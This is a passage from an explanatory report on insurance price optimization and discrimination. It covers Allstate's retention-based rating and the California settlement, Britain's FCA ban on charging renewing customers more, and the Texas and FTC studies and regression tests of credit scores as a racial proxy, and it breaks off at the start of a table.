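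The company had defended the method at greater length to regulators, arguing that insurers had always eased customers from old rates to new ones and that CGR replaced "an ad hoc, judgmental practice" with a consistent calculation. It also pointed out that the changes were often revenue neutral, with increases and decreases canceling out, and that regulators had already approved every variable in the algorithm. Consistency is an advantage, but Cabin complained that the consistent rule treated similar customers differently. Revenue neutrality is a defense against a charge of excessive rates, but it has little bearing on unfair discrimination. The approval of each variable is an even weaker defense, since Louisiana's Piazza objected less to the variables than to raising a customer's premium because the customer was unlikely to leave.

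Two actuaries who supported Allstate, one of whom had done his analysis on its behalf, argued that CGR solves "premium reversal", a problem that can arise when an insurer caps increases. J. Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation of America answered in Carrier Management's *CFA's Hunter Reacts in Actuarial Battle* (2016) that the problem was rare and would not exist if insurers didn't cap increases. He also disputed the premise that the indicated rates in filings are accurate. That doubt also applies to Hunter's side, because estimates of an overcharge use the same rates.

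Over about a decade Allstate proposed plans with CGR, or a successor called Table Assignment Number (TAN) Group Rating, in at least 39 states. Regulators reacted in very different ways:

- Maryland and Georgia rejected a plan. Georgia did so in 2019, after Allstate had told its regulators that TAN was not price optimization and that the term had no consistent definition.
- Florida told Allstate in 2014 that basing premiums on a customer's "modeled reaction to rate changes" was unfairly discriminatory, and let the company withdraw. Allstate also withdrew plans in Louisiana and Rhode Island after questions from regulators.
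- Utah and Colorado made Allstate remove the retention models.
- Arizona, Arkansas, Illinois, Iowa, Michigan, Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Wisconsin had plans in force in 2020 that mentioned a retention model.

Missouri's presence on the last list is surprising because its regulator had opposed price optimization in January 2016. The regulator may have decided that Allstate's version was lawful, or it may not have examined it. Of the ten states, only Arkansas gave the reporters an explanation. Its spokesman said that state law bans insurers only from grouping customers partly by race, color, creed or national origin.

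In other states, regulators apparently did not know what they had approved. Allstate told Ohio in 2016 that it was using retention models in 23 states. New Mexico's officials did not know whether theirs was one of them, since they had approved the filing without review. Nevada's officials said that, as far as they knew, Allstate had never had such a model there, and West Virginia's could find no record of one. Allstate maintained that its plans in both of those states contained retention models.

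### A lawsuit over ordinary discounts in California

Allstate could not add a factor like CGR in California on its own. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, car insurance premiums must depend mainly on driving record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. Insurers may use other factors only if the state's insurance commissioner has adopted them by regulation.

Andrea Stevenson, an Allstate customer for more than 25 years, sued the company in federal court in August 2015. She accused it of charging some policyholders more than others with the same risk because they were more willing to accept increases. Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote Proposition 103 and founded the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, said in The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* that Allstate's actuaries had used what they knew about price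 elasticity when they chose values for the permitted factors. That would be ratebook optimization, which leaves no unfamiliar factor in the filing for a regulator to notice.

In March 2016 the court paused the lawsuit and asked the insurance commissioner to investigate first, because the commissioner had primary jurisdiction over insurance rates. The investigation soon stalled. Allstate's *Respondents' Motion to Compel Discovery Against the California Department of Insurance* states that the two sides agreed in July 2016 on what information Allstate would provide. Communication stopped in September, after Allstate asked what would happen if the Department found no evidence of price optimization. Nearly two years passed before the federal court asked about progress.

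In April 2018 the commissioner, Dave Jones, announced a public hearing on whether and how Allstate had used illegal price optimization, and how this had affected policyholders. Stevenson and Consumer Watchdog joined the proceeding. Allstate objected that the Department was running an investigation under the rules of a trial while refusing to give the company any documents.

The parties also disagreed about how to define price optimization. The Department had defined it by willingness to pay in its 2015 notice, then added the likelihood that a customer would buy, renew or go to a competitor in its 2018 document requests. Stevenson's lawyers included any characteristic unrelated to risk. Allstate argued that only the 2015 wording should count. Under that wording, someone had to prove that the company took willingness to pay into account, so the case depended heavily on evidence from inside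 Allstate.

### Two reviews by the same actuary

Allstate had filed the disputed rating plan in September 2011. Consumer Watchdog challenged it two months later and hired an actuary, Allan Schwartz, who spent more than 100 hours on the filing and extra material from the company. In July 2012 the Department, Consumer Watchdog and Allstate settled all their differences over the plan, and the Department approved a revised version.

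Schwartz examined the plan again for the new proceeding and reached a very different conclusion. In testimony filed in October 2021, he wrote that Allstate had considered elasticity of demand in setting premiums from 2012 onward. According to his calculation, as summarized in Consumer Watchdog's *Case Update*, Allstate overcharged customers entitled to a discount for "distinguished" drivers or for holding several Allstate policies by a total of about $1.03 billion between 2012 and 2021. He calculated that the discounts were too small because the rating factors Allstate had selected for these customers were higher than the indicated ones.

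Edward Cimini Jr., an actuary at the Department, reached a similar conclusion about drivers with more than 39 years of experience, a group he considered unlikely to shop around. He wrote that Allstate's selections "were not based on underlying costs". Cimini had read the filed documents, internal company documents and depositions of Allstate employees.

Allstate relied on the 2012 approval, arguing that the Department and Consumer Watchdog had already found the same rates lawful when the industry was well aware of price optimization. That is awkward for Allstate's accusers, especially Schwartz. But he had since gained access to documents Allstate produced in the litigation, which according to Consumer Watchdog showed that the company knew these customers were unlikely to leave. The Department had issued its notice in 2015, after the approval. The approval was also part of a negotiated settlement,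 in which the parties may have accepted rates they still doubted.

Allstate also said it had never used price optimization to set premiums in California, because it did not consider anyone's willingness to pay. But it had used the term with investors. In a 2011 securities filing, Allstate described using underwriting information, pricing and discounts to attract customers and wrote, "We call this price optimization". In 2013 its chief executive credited price optimization with helping to retain customers. These statements concerned the whole company and used the term loosely, so they don't establish what its actuaries did in California. The internal documents might have shown that, but Consumer Watchdog published Schwartz's testimony only in redacted form.

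### A test that does not depend on intent

To decide which customers would share the settlement money, the parties defined the class by rating factors that Allstate had selected above both the current and indicated values.

Suppose the factor for customers with several policies is currently 0.90 and the claims data indicate 0.85. An insurer that wants to phase in the change might select 0.88, and one that distrusts the new data might stay at 0.90. Neither reason explains a selection of 0.93, which moves these customers away from the value the data support. On a premium of $1,000 before the discount, they would pay $930 instead of $850.

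Anyone with the current, indicated and selected values can apply this test, without a retention model, an internal email or an employee's testimony. The result is the same whether the insurer calls its method price optimization, competitive adjustment or judgment. The test also suited a settlement because Allstate could identify and pay class members without conceding anything about its motives.

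The test can still wrongly flag a selection. If the insurer lowers its base rate from $1,000 to $950 while raising a customer's factor from 0.90 to 0.93, the customer pays $883.50, less than the previous $900. More seriously, the test misses some overcharges. An insurer that keeps the factor at 0.90 because these customers are loyal overcharges them by $50 and passes. Applied to whole premiums, the test would have cleared almost every price in the Maryland filing, because Allstate designed CGR to keep prices between the current and indicated rates. The man who was due to save thousands of dollars but would have saved $26 would not have been in the class. To detect that practice, Maryland had to compare how far different customers' prices moved toward their indicated rates.

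### A billion dollars alleged and $25 million paid

An administrative law judge scheduled the California hearing for May 10, 2022. Early that year the parties agreed to try mediation instead, and they eventually settled. The federal court granted the settlement final approval on May 22, 2024, almost nine years after Stevenson sued.

Tycko & Zavareei's *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024), an announcement by one of the law firms that represented the class, gives the settlement terms. Without admitting wrongdoing, Allstate agreed to pay $25 million to settle the claims of more than 1.2 million policyholders, or about $21 each before any legal fees. It also filed a new California rating plan and promised not to use any form of price optimization to set car insurance rates there.

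The payment came to about 2.4% of the overcharge that Schwartz had estimated, though the two figures measure slightly different things. According to Consumer Watchdog, Schwartz counted selections above the indicated value, whereas the class definition required them to be above the current value too. Schwartz was also one side's expert, and Allstate never got to cross-examine him on his estimate at a hearing. If the commissioner had ruled against Allstate, the potential penalties would have been far larger than either sum. The law allowed $5,000 for each violation, or $10,000 if it was willful, and Consumer Watchdog counted about 4.3 million violations, which comes to nearly $22 billion at the lower rate.

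There was no hearing on the merits, and the commissioner never ruled on any of the three questions that Jones had asked in 2018, so the $1 billion overcharge remains an allegation. California's insurers also never learned whether the 2015 notice covers a company that knows which customers are loyal and selects a high factor for them, but denies that their loyalty influenced the choice.

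## Britain's ban on charging loyal customers more

Since January 2022, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, has barred home and motor insurers from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge the same person as a new customer. The rule applies whatever the insurer's reasons for charging more, so it avoids the question California never settled.

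Two events in 2018 led to the rule. In September the charity Citizens Advice complained to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about loyalty pricing in five markets, including home insurance. It used a "super-complaint", a special procedure for designated consumer bodies. In December the CMA recommended that the FCA find ways to tackle price walking, which means raising a customer's price at each renewal because long-standing customers seldom leave. The FCA had already found in its own review of home insurers that long-standing customers paid significantly more than newer ones, and in October it had opened a study of the home and motor insurance markets.

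### Measuring what loyalty cost

The FCA had no rate filings to read, so it asked firms for the prices their customers had paid. *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), the study's interim report, draws on nearly 7 million home insurance policy records and 10 million motor records for 2014 to 2018, from 24 insurers and intermediaries that set prices. The FCA also obtained information on the firms' pricing models and strategies, surveyed more than 10,000 customers online, and matched some of their answers to their policies.

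To compare customers with different risks, it calculated a margin for each policy:

customer margin = (premium − expected claims) ÷ premium

This is 100% minus the expected loss ratio from the NAIC white paper, so a loss ratio of 70% means a margin of 30%. The margin has to cover the insurer's expenses as well as its profit.

Insurers' average margin was 11 percentage points higher on renewing motor customers than on new ones. In home insurance the difference was 16 to 21 points, depending on the type of policy. Long-standing customers also tend to be older and are more likely to have policies that renew automatically, but the gap remained when the FCA used a regression to control for such characteristics. The expected margin on a customer of more than ten years was about 25 points higher than on a new customer in motor insurance and 32 points higher in home insurance. For a driver with expected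 claims of £210, increasing the margin from 15% to 40% raises the premium from £247 to £350.

Margins on individual policies rose at each of the first five renewals, but only slightly after that. The average margin kept climbing partly because firms charged higher margins to people they expected to renew, and those people made up a larger share of long-standing customers.

Only one firm in the sample applied a uniform margin to all its business. Most used models to predict whether a customer would renew, whether a new customer would buy and what extras a customer might add. Firms' pricing models used between under 50 and over 400 factors. The factors used to adjust margins or set the final price included the customer's browser, the time of day and where the customer shopped. At least one firm charged higher margins to customers whose policies renewed automatically. The FCA concluded that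 most firms used complex and opaque techniques to identify the people least likely to switch.

The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders paid premiums at least 50% above the market average for their risk in 2018, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average. The estimate covers a single year, so it includes some people who had a low introductory price earlier. Not all of these policyholders were loyal customers, since nearly half of the motor customers paying high prices had been with their insurer for less than four years. The FCA found no evidence that the industry's overall profits were excessive, which is consistent with firms using the money from loyal customers to sell below cost to new ones.

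### The equivalent new business price

The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021) contains the final rules and the reasons for them. The renewal price may not exceed the "equivalent new business price", the price the firm would offer the customer for the policy if they were new. The firm calculates this price when it prepares the renewal notice and must assume the customer uses the same sales channel as when they first bought the policy.

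Take a driver who originally bought her policy through a price comparison website. The insurer would now quote a new customer with her details £480 on that site and add a £30 shopping voucher. The voucher counts as cash, so the equivalent new business price is £450, and her renewal price can't be higher than that.

The limit doesn't depend on what she paid last year. If she paid £380, the insurer may raise her premium by £70, to £450. If she has had a crash that would add £100 to a new customer's quote, her limit rises by £100 too. But if the insurer just wants to charge her £500, it has to raise its quote to similar new customers by £50, which could push it down the list on comparison sites, where the cheapest offers come first. The rule therefore uses competition for new customers to protect those who never shop around.

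This ban is simpler to enforce than the US bans, which require a regulator to judge whether a price difference reflects cost. The FCA can compare two prices from the same firm without deciding what either driver should cost to insure. The drawback is that a firm may still charge a higher margin to a new customer who seems unlikely to compare prices, provided it would charge a similar renewing customer no more.

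The rule also limits gradual transitions of the kind Allstate proposed in Maryland. A British insurer that raises its prices for new customers may phase in the increase for existing ones, because it may always charge them less than the limit, but it can't phase in a decrease. If the new-customer price for a given driver falls from £450 to £400, the insurer can charge an existing customer with the same details no more than £400 at the next renewal.

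Several respondents to the FCA's consultation warned that people who switched often, including young drivers and people on low incomes, would pay more. The FCA accepted that this could happen but argued that many introductory prices were unsustainably low and that less switching would cut costs for everyone. It expected consumers to save £4.2 billion over ten years. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* page attributes the change from the first published estimate of £3.7 billion to an error in its code.

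### Ways around the limit

A firm that sets both prices in a comparison can try to manipulate either one. The FCA's rulebook chapter, *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing*, covers many such tactics.

| What a firm might try | How the rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Give new customers a discount, cashback or a free month | It counts toward the new-customer price; toys, carbon offsetting and a chance to win back the premium do not |
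| Keep loyal customers in a product it has stopped selling | The firm must use the price of the closest product that it or its group still sells, adjusted for differences in cost |
| Move customers to a sister company, where they count as new | Not allowed if the main effect on those customers is a higher price |
| Renew customers into a product that is only superficially different | Treated the same way |
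| Close a cheap sales channel so that a dearer one sets the limit | Firms should not close channels selectively for this purpose |
| Recover the money through fees, add-ons or charges for paying monthly | These may not be higher because the customer is renewing |

Applying the ban takes judgment when insurers price new customers using information that doesn't exist for renewing ones. For example, insurers may give new customers a discount for getting a quote well before the policy starts, but renewing customers have no equivalent date. The FCA considered prescribing a substitute for such missing information but let firms choose their own, as long as the result doesn't systematically penalize long-standing customers.

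Tactics that use several brands are harder to police. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) describe one called brand cycling in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. Suppose an insurer launches a brand at £400, attracts many customers, and then raises the price to £500 for both new and existing customers. Few new customers then choose it, so the insurer launches or revives a second brand at £400. Within each brand, new and renewing customers pay the same, but someone who stays with the first brand pays £100 more than a newcomer to the second. A firm can do something similar with tiers by renaming its current policy "Silver" and selling a cheaper "Bronze" version to new customers.

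Chan and colleagues, economists at the FCA, do not say that any firm has done either. They cite figures from the comparison site Go.Compare showing that the number of basic "essentials" car policies almost tripled after the rule took effect. The increase could be a sign of tiered pricing, but demand for cheap policies may have risen anyway because household budgets were under pressure. The FCA judges such strategies case by case.

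Ireland's central bank brought a narrower ban into force in July 2022. Irish home and motor insurers may still offer discounts to new customers and withdraw them at the first renewal. From the second renewal onward, they may not charge a customer more than they would charge an equivalent customer renewing for the first time. If a driver's risk and the insurer's rates stay the same, the driver could pay €400 as a new customer and €480 at the first renewal, but no more than €480 after that. Insurers can still offer cheap deals to people who switch, so customers still have a reason to switch every year.

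### Attestations and data reports

The FCA combined the price limit with two regular checks. By March 31 each year, a senior manager had to sign an attestation that the firm complied with the pricing rules, and a firm that could not attest had to explain why. Firms also had to report pricing data, which let the FCA compare outcomes by tenure, the length of time customers had held their policies. *Regulatory Timeline*, from the compliance consultancy ICSR, gives March 31, 2022, as the first attestation date and the six months to June 30 as the first period for data.

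Firms also had to keep written evidence, such as minutes of pricing committees, tests of whether prices rose with tenure, and details of any independent oversight. The FCA soon checked this evidence at 48 brokers and 18 insurers that together accounted for more than 70% of the market. Only 11 of the 66 had records that met its expectations, according to Insurance Age's *Under 20% of firms meet FCA expectations on attestation records*. Many managers therefore had little documented basis for what they signed, though poor records don't prove that a firm overcharged anyone.

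The FCA (2025) has since deleted the attestation requirement. Insurance Age's *FCA looks at removing further unnecessary data reporting* reported the FCA as saying there were "more proportionate ways" to keep senior managers accountable. Firms must still keep records, and the rules still require them to give those records to "the person responsible for the attestation". The data reports also survived, although *Simplifying the insurance rules* (Wieckowski, Player and colleagues, 2025) noted that the FCA might change them for 2027. Losing the data reports would matter more than losing the attestation, because the FCA can use them to find problems that a firm has missed.

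### What happened to prices

For the 2025 evaluation, the FCA collected a new sample of about 10% of customers at 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers. The sample covered January 2019 to March 2024 and contained about 7.8 million home records and 11.7 million motor records.

| | New customers | Existing customers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, 2019–2021 | £176.64 | £272.02 | Existing customers paid £95.38 more |
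| Home, 2022–early 2024 | £222.36 | £271.53 | Existing customers paid £49.17 more |
| Motor, 2019–2021 | £458.24 | £437.48 | New customers paid £20.76 more |
| Motor, 2022–early 2024 | £569.38 | £460.19 | New customers paid £109.19 more |

The price gap between new and existing home insurance customers almost halved, but nearly all of the change came from new customers paying about £46 more. Existing customers paid 49 pence less, which is better for them than it looks because the figures are not adjusted for inflation and the expected cost of home claims rose sharply over the period.

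In motor insurance, Chan and colleagues count a wider gap between new and existing customers' prices as a success, because equal margins produce different prices when the two groups differ in risk. Suppose a new customer has expected claims of £400, an existing customer has expected claims of £300, and both pay £450. The insurer's margin is 11% on the new customer and 33% on the existing one. If the insurer ended price walking by charging both a margin of 25%, the new customer would pay £533 and the existing customer £400, a gap of £133.

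The argument is sound, but it means the price gap alone can't show whether the rule worked. The gap would also widen if new customers had become riskier. Margins are better evidence, and in both markets they rose much less steeply with tenure after 2022 than before. They did still rise, though, and the two periods are not perfectly comparable because several firms had changed how they estimated expected claims.

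### Whether the ban lowered the average price

Ending price walking could leave the average price unchanged, with loyal customers paying less and new ones paying more. To find out whether the average fell, the FCA needed to separate the ban's effect from inflation and the aftermath of the pandemic. The ban covered every firm, so the FCA compared parts of the market where price walking had been common with parts where it had been rare.

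The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) sets out the method. The analysts divided the policies into about 15,000 groupings that shared an insurer, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each grouping, they used a regression on 2021 data to estimate how much the margin rose with each extra year of tenure. They called this the price-walking coefficient. They then fitted a second equation to prices from 2019 onward:

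price = grouping effect + month effect + β × (price-walking coefficient, if after January 1, 2022)

The grouping effect accounts for lasting differences between groupings, and the month effect for anything that moves all prices together, such as general inflation. β then measures whether prices changed differently where price walking had been heavier. If one grouping had walked its prices and another hadn't, and the first's prices fell £20 relative to the second's after the ban, the method would attribute the £20 to the ban. To get an average effect, the analysts multiplied β by the fall in the average price-walking coefficient.

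For motor insurance, the estimated reduction was £6.63 per policy (95% confidence interval £0.68 to £12.59). Across 27.9 million policies a year, that comes to about £185 million annually and £1.6 billion over ten years (range £163 million to £3.0 billion). The forecast for motor had been £2.5 billion. For home insurance, the analysts found no statistically significant effect and estimated no saving. Chan and colleagues suggest that competition may be weaker in home insurance, since the ten largest insurers have about 80% of the market, or that the effect may have been too small for their method to detect.

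The design is a reasonable way to handle the lack of a control group, and the analysts found that prices in the different groupings had moved in parallel before the ban. But it works only if the ban didn't affect prices in groupings with little price walking, and the analysts acknowledge in the technical annex that they can't be fully confident of this. A firm that had never walked its prices might have raised them once its rivals stopped offering cheap introductory deals. The analysts would then find a relative fall among the price walkers even if the average customer saved nothing.

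On the other hand, the estimate may be too low because the "before" period already contains some of the ban's effect. Many firms told the FCA that they had changed their pricing before January 2022.

The confidence interval may also be too narrow, because the calculation treats each estimated price-walking coefficient as if it were known exactly. An interval only 12% wider would include zero. The evidence therefore favors a small reduction in motor prices, but the £1.6 billion total is much less certain than the change in margins.

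The evaluation can't show whether the loyal customers who benefited were vulnerable people who struggled to shop around or wealthy people who didn't bother, because the FCA's data did not distinguish between them. It also can't establish that cheaper policies were as good as before. The compulsory excess, the part of a claim that the customer must pay, rose in motor insurance after 2022, but average payouts were broadly stable and the evaluation does not attribute the rise to the ban.

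Most of the compliance costs that firms reported were higher than forecast.

| Average cost per firm | Forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms, one-off | £2.2 million | £5.0 million |
| Large firms, one-off | £9.4 million | £6.3 million |
| Small firms, each year | £0.3 million | £0.8 million |
| Large firms, each year | £0.7 million | £1.2 million |

These figures cover the whole package of reforms, which also made it easier to cancel automatic renewal and required products to offer fair value. They come from only six small and five large firms that chose to answer, and firms with high costs had more reason to do so.

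### Breaches and Direct Line's redress

In some groupings, margins still rose with tenure after 2022, even when the analysts controlled for characteristics such as age and location. The FCA's supervisors investigated firms whose data showed this pattern and generally accepted their explanations. Most of the breaches they found were technical errors, such as a system failing to update the price when a customer's details changed. A few came from misunderstanding the rules. Chan and colleagues report no evidence of deliberate evasion, but they don't say how many breaches there were or give the total compensation.

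One of the accepted explanations shows a limit of the rule. Suppose a firm has 200 new customers. It earns a 10% margin on the 100 who compare prices carefully and 30% on the 100 who don't, so its average margin is 20%. Five years later, 20 of the careful shoppers and 60 of the others remain, and the average margin is 25%. The firm has complied because it hasn't raised its margin on any customer. Yet it earns more from people who don't shop around, which is close to what the US states set out to ban. A regulator looking only at averages by tenure could not distinguish this firm from one that was walking its prices.

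The best-known case of redress involves Direct Line, one of Britain's largest home and motor insurers. In September 2023 it announced that it had miscalculated the equivalent new business price for some customers, who had therefore paid too much to renew. It blamed an error in how it had implemented the rules and expected to repay about £30 million. Because the rule limits the price, Direct Line owed these customers money whether or not it had meant to overcharge them. The announcement came 20 months after the ban took effect, a much shorter wait than Allstate's customers had in California.

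## Credit scores, occupations and the test for a proxy

To detect proxy discrimination, a regulator has to work out how much of a variable's predictive power comes from its link with a protected trait. Comparing two prices from the same firm, as the FCA does, can't reveal this. Much of the early US work on the problem concerned credit-based insurance scores.

A credit-based insurance score condenses a person's credit history into one number, using factors such as late payments, bankruptcies and the age of accounts. Insurers use it to predict claims, not whether the customer will pay the premium. According to *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a Federal Trade Commission report to Congress, insurers adopted the scores from the mid-1990s, and by 2007 every major car insurer used them in some way. Critics saw no persuasive reason why credit history should predict claims, and said the scores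 raised premiums for low-income and minority customers.

### What Texas tested

Jose Montemayor, the Texas insurance commissioner, initially suspected that the scores appeared to predict claims only because they overlapped with other variables. He thought that if this were true, he could ban them as a surrogate for an unlawful factor.

After the Texas legislature ordered a study of insurers' use of credit information, the Texas Department of Insurance used a data call to get about 2 million car and homeowners' policies from six large insurance groups. To find out customers' race, it sent their details to the state's Department of Public Safety, which matched about 80% of the car insurance customers to its own records. The insurance department then used a list of surnames to identify Hispanic customers. *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004) reported that Black customers'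 average credit scores were roughly 10% to 35% worse than white customers', depending on the insurer. Hispanic customers' scores were 5% to 25% worse.

A month later, Montemayor (2005) sent the legislature a second analysis, which added the usual rating variables, such as territory, driving record and the driver's age. The 10% of customers with the worst credit scores still typically had 1.5 to 2 times the claims costs of the 10% with the best. For car liability insurance, credit scores were about as useful as territory or driving record. Montemayor concluded that credit scores were not a surrogate for race and that he had no legal basis for banning them.

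That conclusion went further than the evidence. The department had race in its database but did not include it as a variable in the second analysis, which therefore showed only that scores added information to the other rating variables. A pure proxy can also add information. In the earlier made-up example, renting predicted claims only because more group B drivers rented, and it would have passed the Texas test if the other variables had not captured the difference between the groups. Montemayor also pointed out that many minority customers had good scores, but that does not rule out a proxy. Homeownership was a proxy in the example even though 200 of the 1,000 group B drivers owned their homes.

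He had a better argument against banning variables solely because they show a demographic disparity. Every rating factor is unevenly distributed among racial groups to some extent, so applying that rule consistently would end pricing by risk.

### The FTC's three steps

Congress had asked the FTC in 2003 to study whether the scores acted as a proxy. The agency obtained policy and claims data for July 2000 to June 2001 from five insurers that together had 27% of the car insurance market. The full sample contained 1.4 million policies. Since insurers did not record race, the FTC inferred it from Social Security records, a Hispanic surname match and the makeup of customers' census blocks.

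Scores predicted claims here too. For damage to other people's property, customers in the lowest-scoring tenth cost insurers 1.7 times as much as those in the highest-scoring tenth, after controlling for other risk factors. The low scorers filed more claims, but their average claim was about the same size. The FTC couldn't say why scores predicted claims. People who are careful with money may also be careful drivers, people in financial trouble may be more distracted or more likely to claim for small damage, and people with low scores may drive more miles per car. The agency could test only the idea that people with low scores spend less on maintenance, which should matter most for old cars. The ratio was 1.81 for the oldest cars and 1.68 for the newest, so maintenance could explain only a small part of the link.

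Scores differed greatly by race. Among African Americans, 26% were in the lowest-scoring tenth of customers and 3% in the highest. The figures for Hispanics were 19% and 5%. Age, gender and neighborhood income explained little of the difference.

The FTC first checked whether credit scores predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group. They did, so scores could not be solely a proxy for race or ethnicity. It then checked whether average claims differed between groups after controlling for other risk factors but not scores, because scores could act as a proxy only if claims differed. African Americans' claims were no higher than white customers' for damage to other people's property, but they were 48% higher for injuries to others and 43% higher for collision damage to their own cars.

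In the last step, the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighborhood income to the model and measured how much the effect of scores shrank. Before the addition, the lowest-scoring tenth cost 2.20 times as much in injury claims as the highest-scoring tenth, and afterward the ratio was 2.10. It fell from 2.03 to 1.93 for collision and from 1.95 to 1.74 for comprehensive cover, which includes theft. It did not fall at all for damage to other people's property. The table shows the effect on each group's predicted claims across all coverages.

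| | Median customer's place in the score ranking | Effect of using scores on predicted claims | The same effect, with race, ethnicity and income controlled for |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 23rd percentile | +10% | +8.9% |
| Hispanics | 32nd percentile | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Non-Hispanic whites | 54th percentile | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asians | 52nd percentile | −4.9% | −4.8% |

The proxy effect is the difference between the last two columns, which is 1.1 percentage points for African Americans (11% of the whole effect) and 0.7 for Hispanics (17%). Other variables also had proxy effects. For Hispanics, the FTC's measure of geographic risk had a larger proxy effect than credit scores did, raising predicted claims by 3.3% without the controls and 2.2% with them.

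The result for comprehensive cover is doubtful. The FTC's geographic measure came from accident claims, so it was a poor guide to car theft, and African Americans and Hispanics are more often victims of car theft. Race may therefore have been a proxy for theft risk in the FTC's model.

The agency also tried to build a fairer score. For its baseline model, it chose 15 of 180 credit variables purely for their ability to predict claims. When it repeated the selection while controlling for race, ethnicity and income, only two of the 15 changed. It then built a model using data from white customers alone, so that no variable could be chosen for its link with race. Eight variables changed, but the new ones measured much the same things, such as late payments and heavy debt. The FTC found no model that narrowed the racial gap in scores and still predicted claims effectively.

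### The dispute over the data

One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, refused to endorse the study. Harbour (2007), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, objected that the policy data came from an earlier industry-sponsored study, and only from insurers that had agreed to share it. The FTC could have ordered insurers to answer under oath, as it had done with 99 oil companies for a study of gasoline prices. Instead it received records it could not trace to particular companies. High-risk drivers were probably underrepresented, and the records omitted some characteristics that insurers used to place customers in price tiers. Harbour thought the true proxy effect might be larger.

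Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007) defended the study in *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, Commissioner William E. Kovacic*. They said the companies had given written assurances in March 2007, about four months before publication, and could face criminal liability if the data were false. They also argued that because insurers did not know their customers' race, they could not have rigged the racial results. This answers the suspicion of tampering well, but it doesn't rule out a biased selection, since some firms in the industry study had declined to share their data with the FTC.

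The three commissioners added that the results agreed with those from Texas and with a separate database of insurance claims. Both sources support the link between scores and claims, and Texas found similar racial differences in scores. But neither repeated the FTC's last step, so the estimate that only a small part of the effect was a proxy effect depends on the FTC's data alone.

The inferred race data also probably made the proxy effect look smaller than it was. If the FTC had assigned race at random, controlling for it would have changed nothing, and the measured proxy effect would have been zero however large the real one was. Partly wrong records generally shrink the measured effect too, but by less. Majoras and colleagues conceded that the methods were imprecise but knew of no better ones.

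Consumer groups made a more basic complaint, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), that insurers could price by hair color if they did not have to explain why a variable predicted claims. The FTC's test cannot settle that objection, because it shows only that race is not the main reason credit scores predict claims. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* (2007) accepted that finding but called the racial differences "a disturbing reminder."

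### The shift in a coefficient

The FTC's last step is the basis of a formal definition of proxy discrimination. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, write it as two regressions on the same prices:

price = constant + φ × suspected proxy + accepted risk factors

price = constant + φ′ × suspected proxy + κ × group + accepted risk factors

Each regression estimates its own constant and weights for the accepted risk factors. The coefficient φ measures the variable's effect when the model ignores the group, and φ′ measures its effect among people of the same group. The difference, φ − φ′, is the part of the effect that came from the variable's link with the group. Huang and Hooker count a variable as a proxy if this difference is statistically significant and more than 10% of φ. They chose the 10% themselves and say that a regulator should fix its threshold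 before looking at the data. A size threshold is necessary because, in a large enough sample, almost any variable will show a statistically significant difference.

Applying their threshold to the FTC's figures gives mixed results. On the logarithmic scale that a GLM uses, the extra controls reduced the coefficient for the lowest-scoring tenth by about 6% for injury claims, 7% for collision and 17% for comprehensive cover. Only the comprehensive figure exceeds the threshold, and the FTC trusted that result least.

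The two tests also use different data. The FTC modeled claims, so it tested whether scores were a proxy in the cost estimate. Huang and Hooker model the prices customers face, which also include whatever the insurer added when it moved from the indicated to the selected rate. They cite research showing that price optimization can undo the fairness of a cost model, so an insurer could pass a test of its claims model but fail a test of its prices.

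A test of whether the shift is significant must account for the fact that both regressions use the same prices, so their errors tend to be correlated. Suppose each coefficient has a standard error of $10 and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Treating them as independent gives the difference a standard error of $14.14, but the correct figure is √(100 + 100 − 180), or about $4.47. A $12 shift is clearly significant with the correct standard error but not with the larger one. When Huang and Hooker tested quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, the usual formula flagged none of them and the corrected one flagged 16. The data described ZIP codes rather than individual drivers, and Huang and Hooker present the exercise as an illustration, not a judgment of any insurer. The FTC had instead used 500 random resamples of its data to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between its two models.

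### Discrimination-free pricing

Once a proxy is detected, the insurer must still decide what it should charge. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) offers one answer. According to *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), it was the first work to define direct and indirect discrimination mathematically. Direct discrimination means that the price explicitly depends on the customer's group. Indirect discrimination, also called proxy discrimination, means that the model has implicitly learned the group from other variables.

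Let μ(x, d) be the expected cost of a customer with permitted characteristics x who belongs to group d. An insurer that charges this amount discriminates directly. If it leaves the group out of its model, its price becomes:

price ignoring group = sum over groups of μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

P(d | x) is the proportion of customers with characteristics x who belong to group d. This is where the proxy gets in. The insurer never records anyone's group, but each price is weighted by the groups that people with those characteristics usually belong to. Lindholm and colleagues replace that proportion with P(d), the group's share of all customers:

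discrimination-free price = sum over groups of μ(x, d) × P(d)

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 drivers, and the only permitted variable is a credit score that is either high or low. Twenty drivers in group A and 60 in group B have low scores. Expected claims in group A are $400 for a driver with a high score and $600 for one with a low score. In group B they are $500 and $700.

Of the 80 drivers with low scores, a quarter are from group A and three-quarters from group B. An insurer that ignores group therefore charges them 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 700 = $675. Two-thirds of the drivers with high scores are from group A, so their price is about $433. The correction gives each group a weight of one half at both scores, because the groups are equal in size. The low-score price becomes (600 + 700) ÷ 2 = $650 and the high-score price becomes $450.

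| | High score | Low score | Average in group A | Average in group B | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
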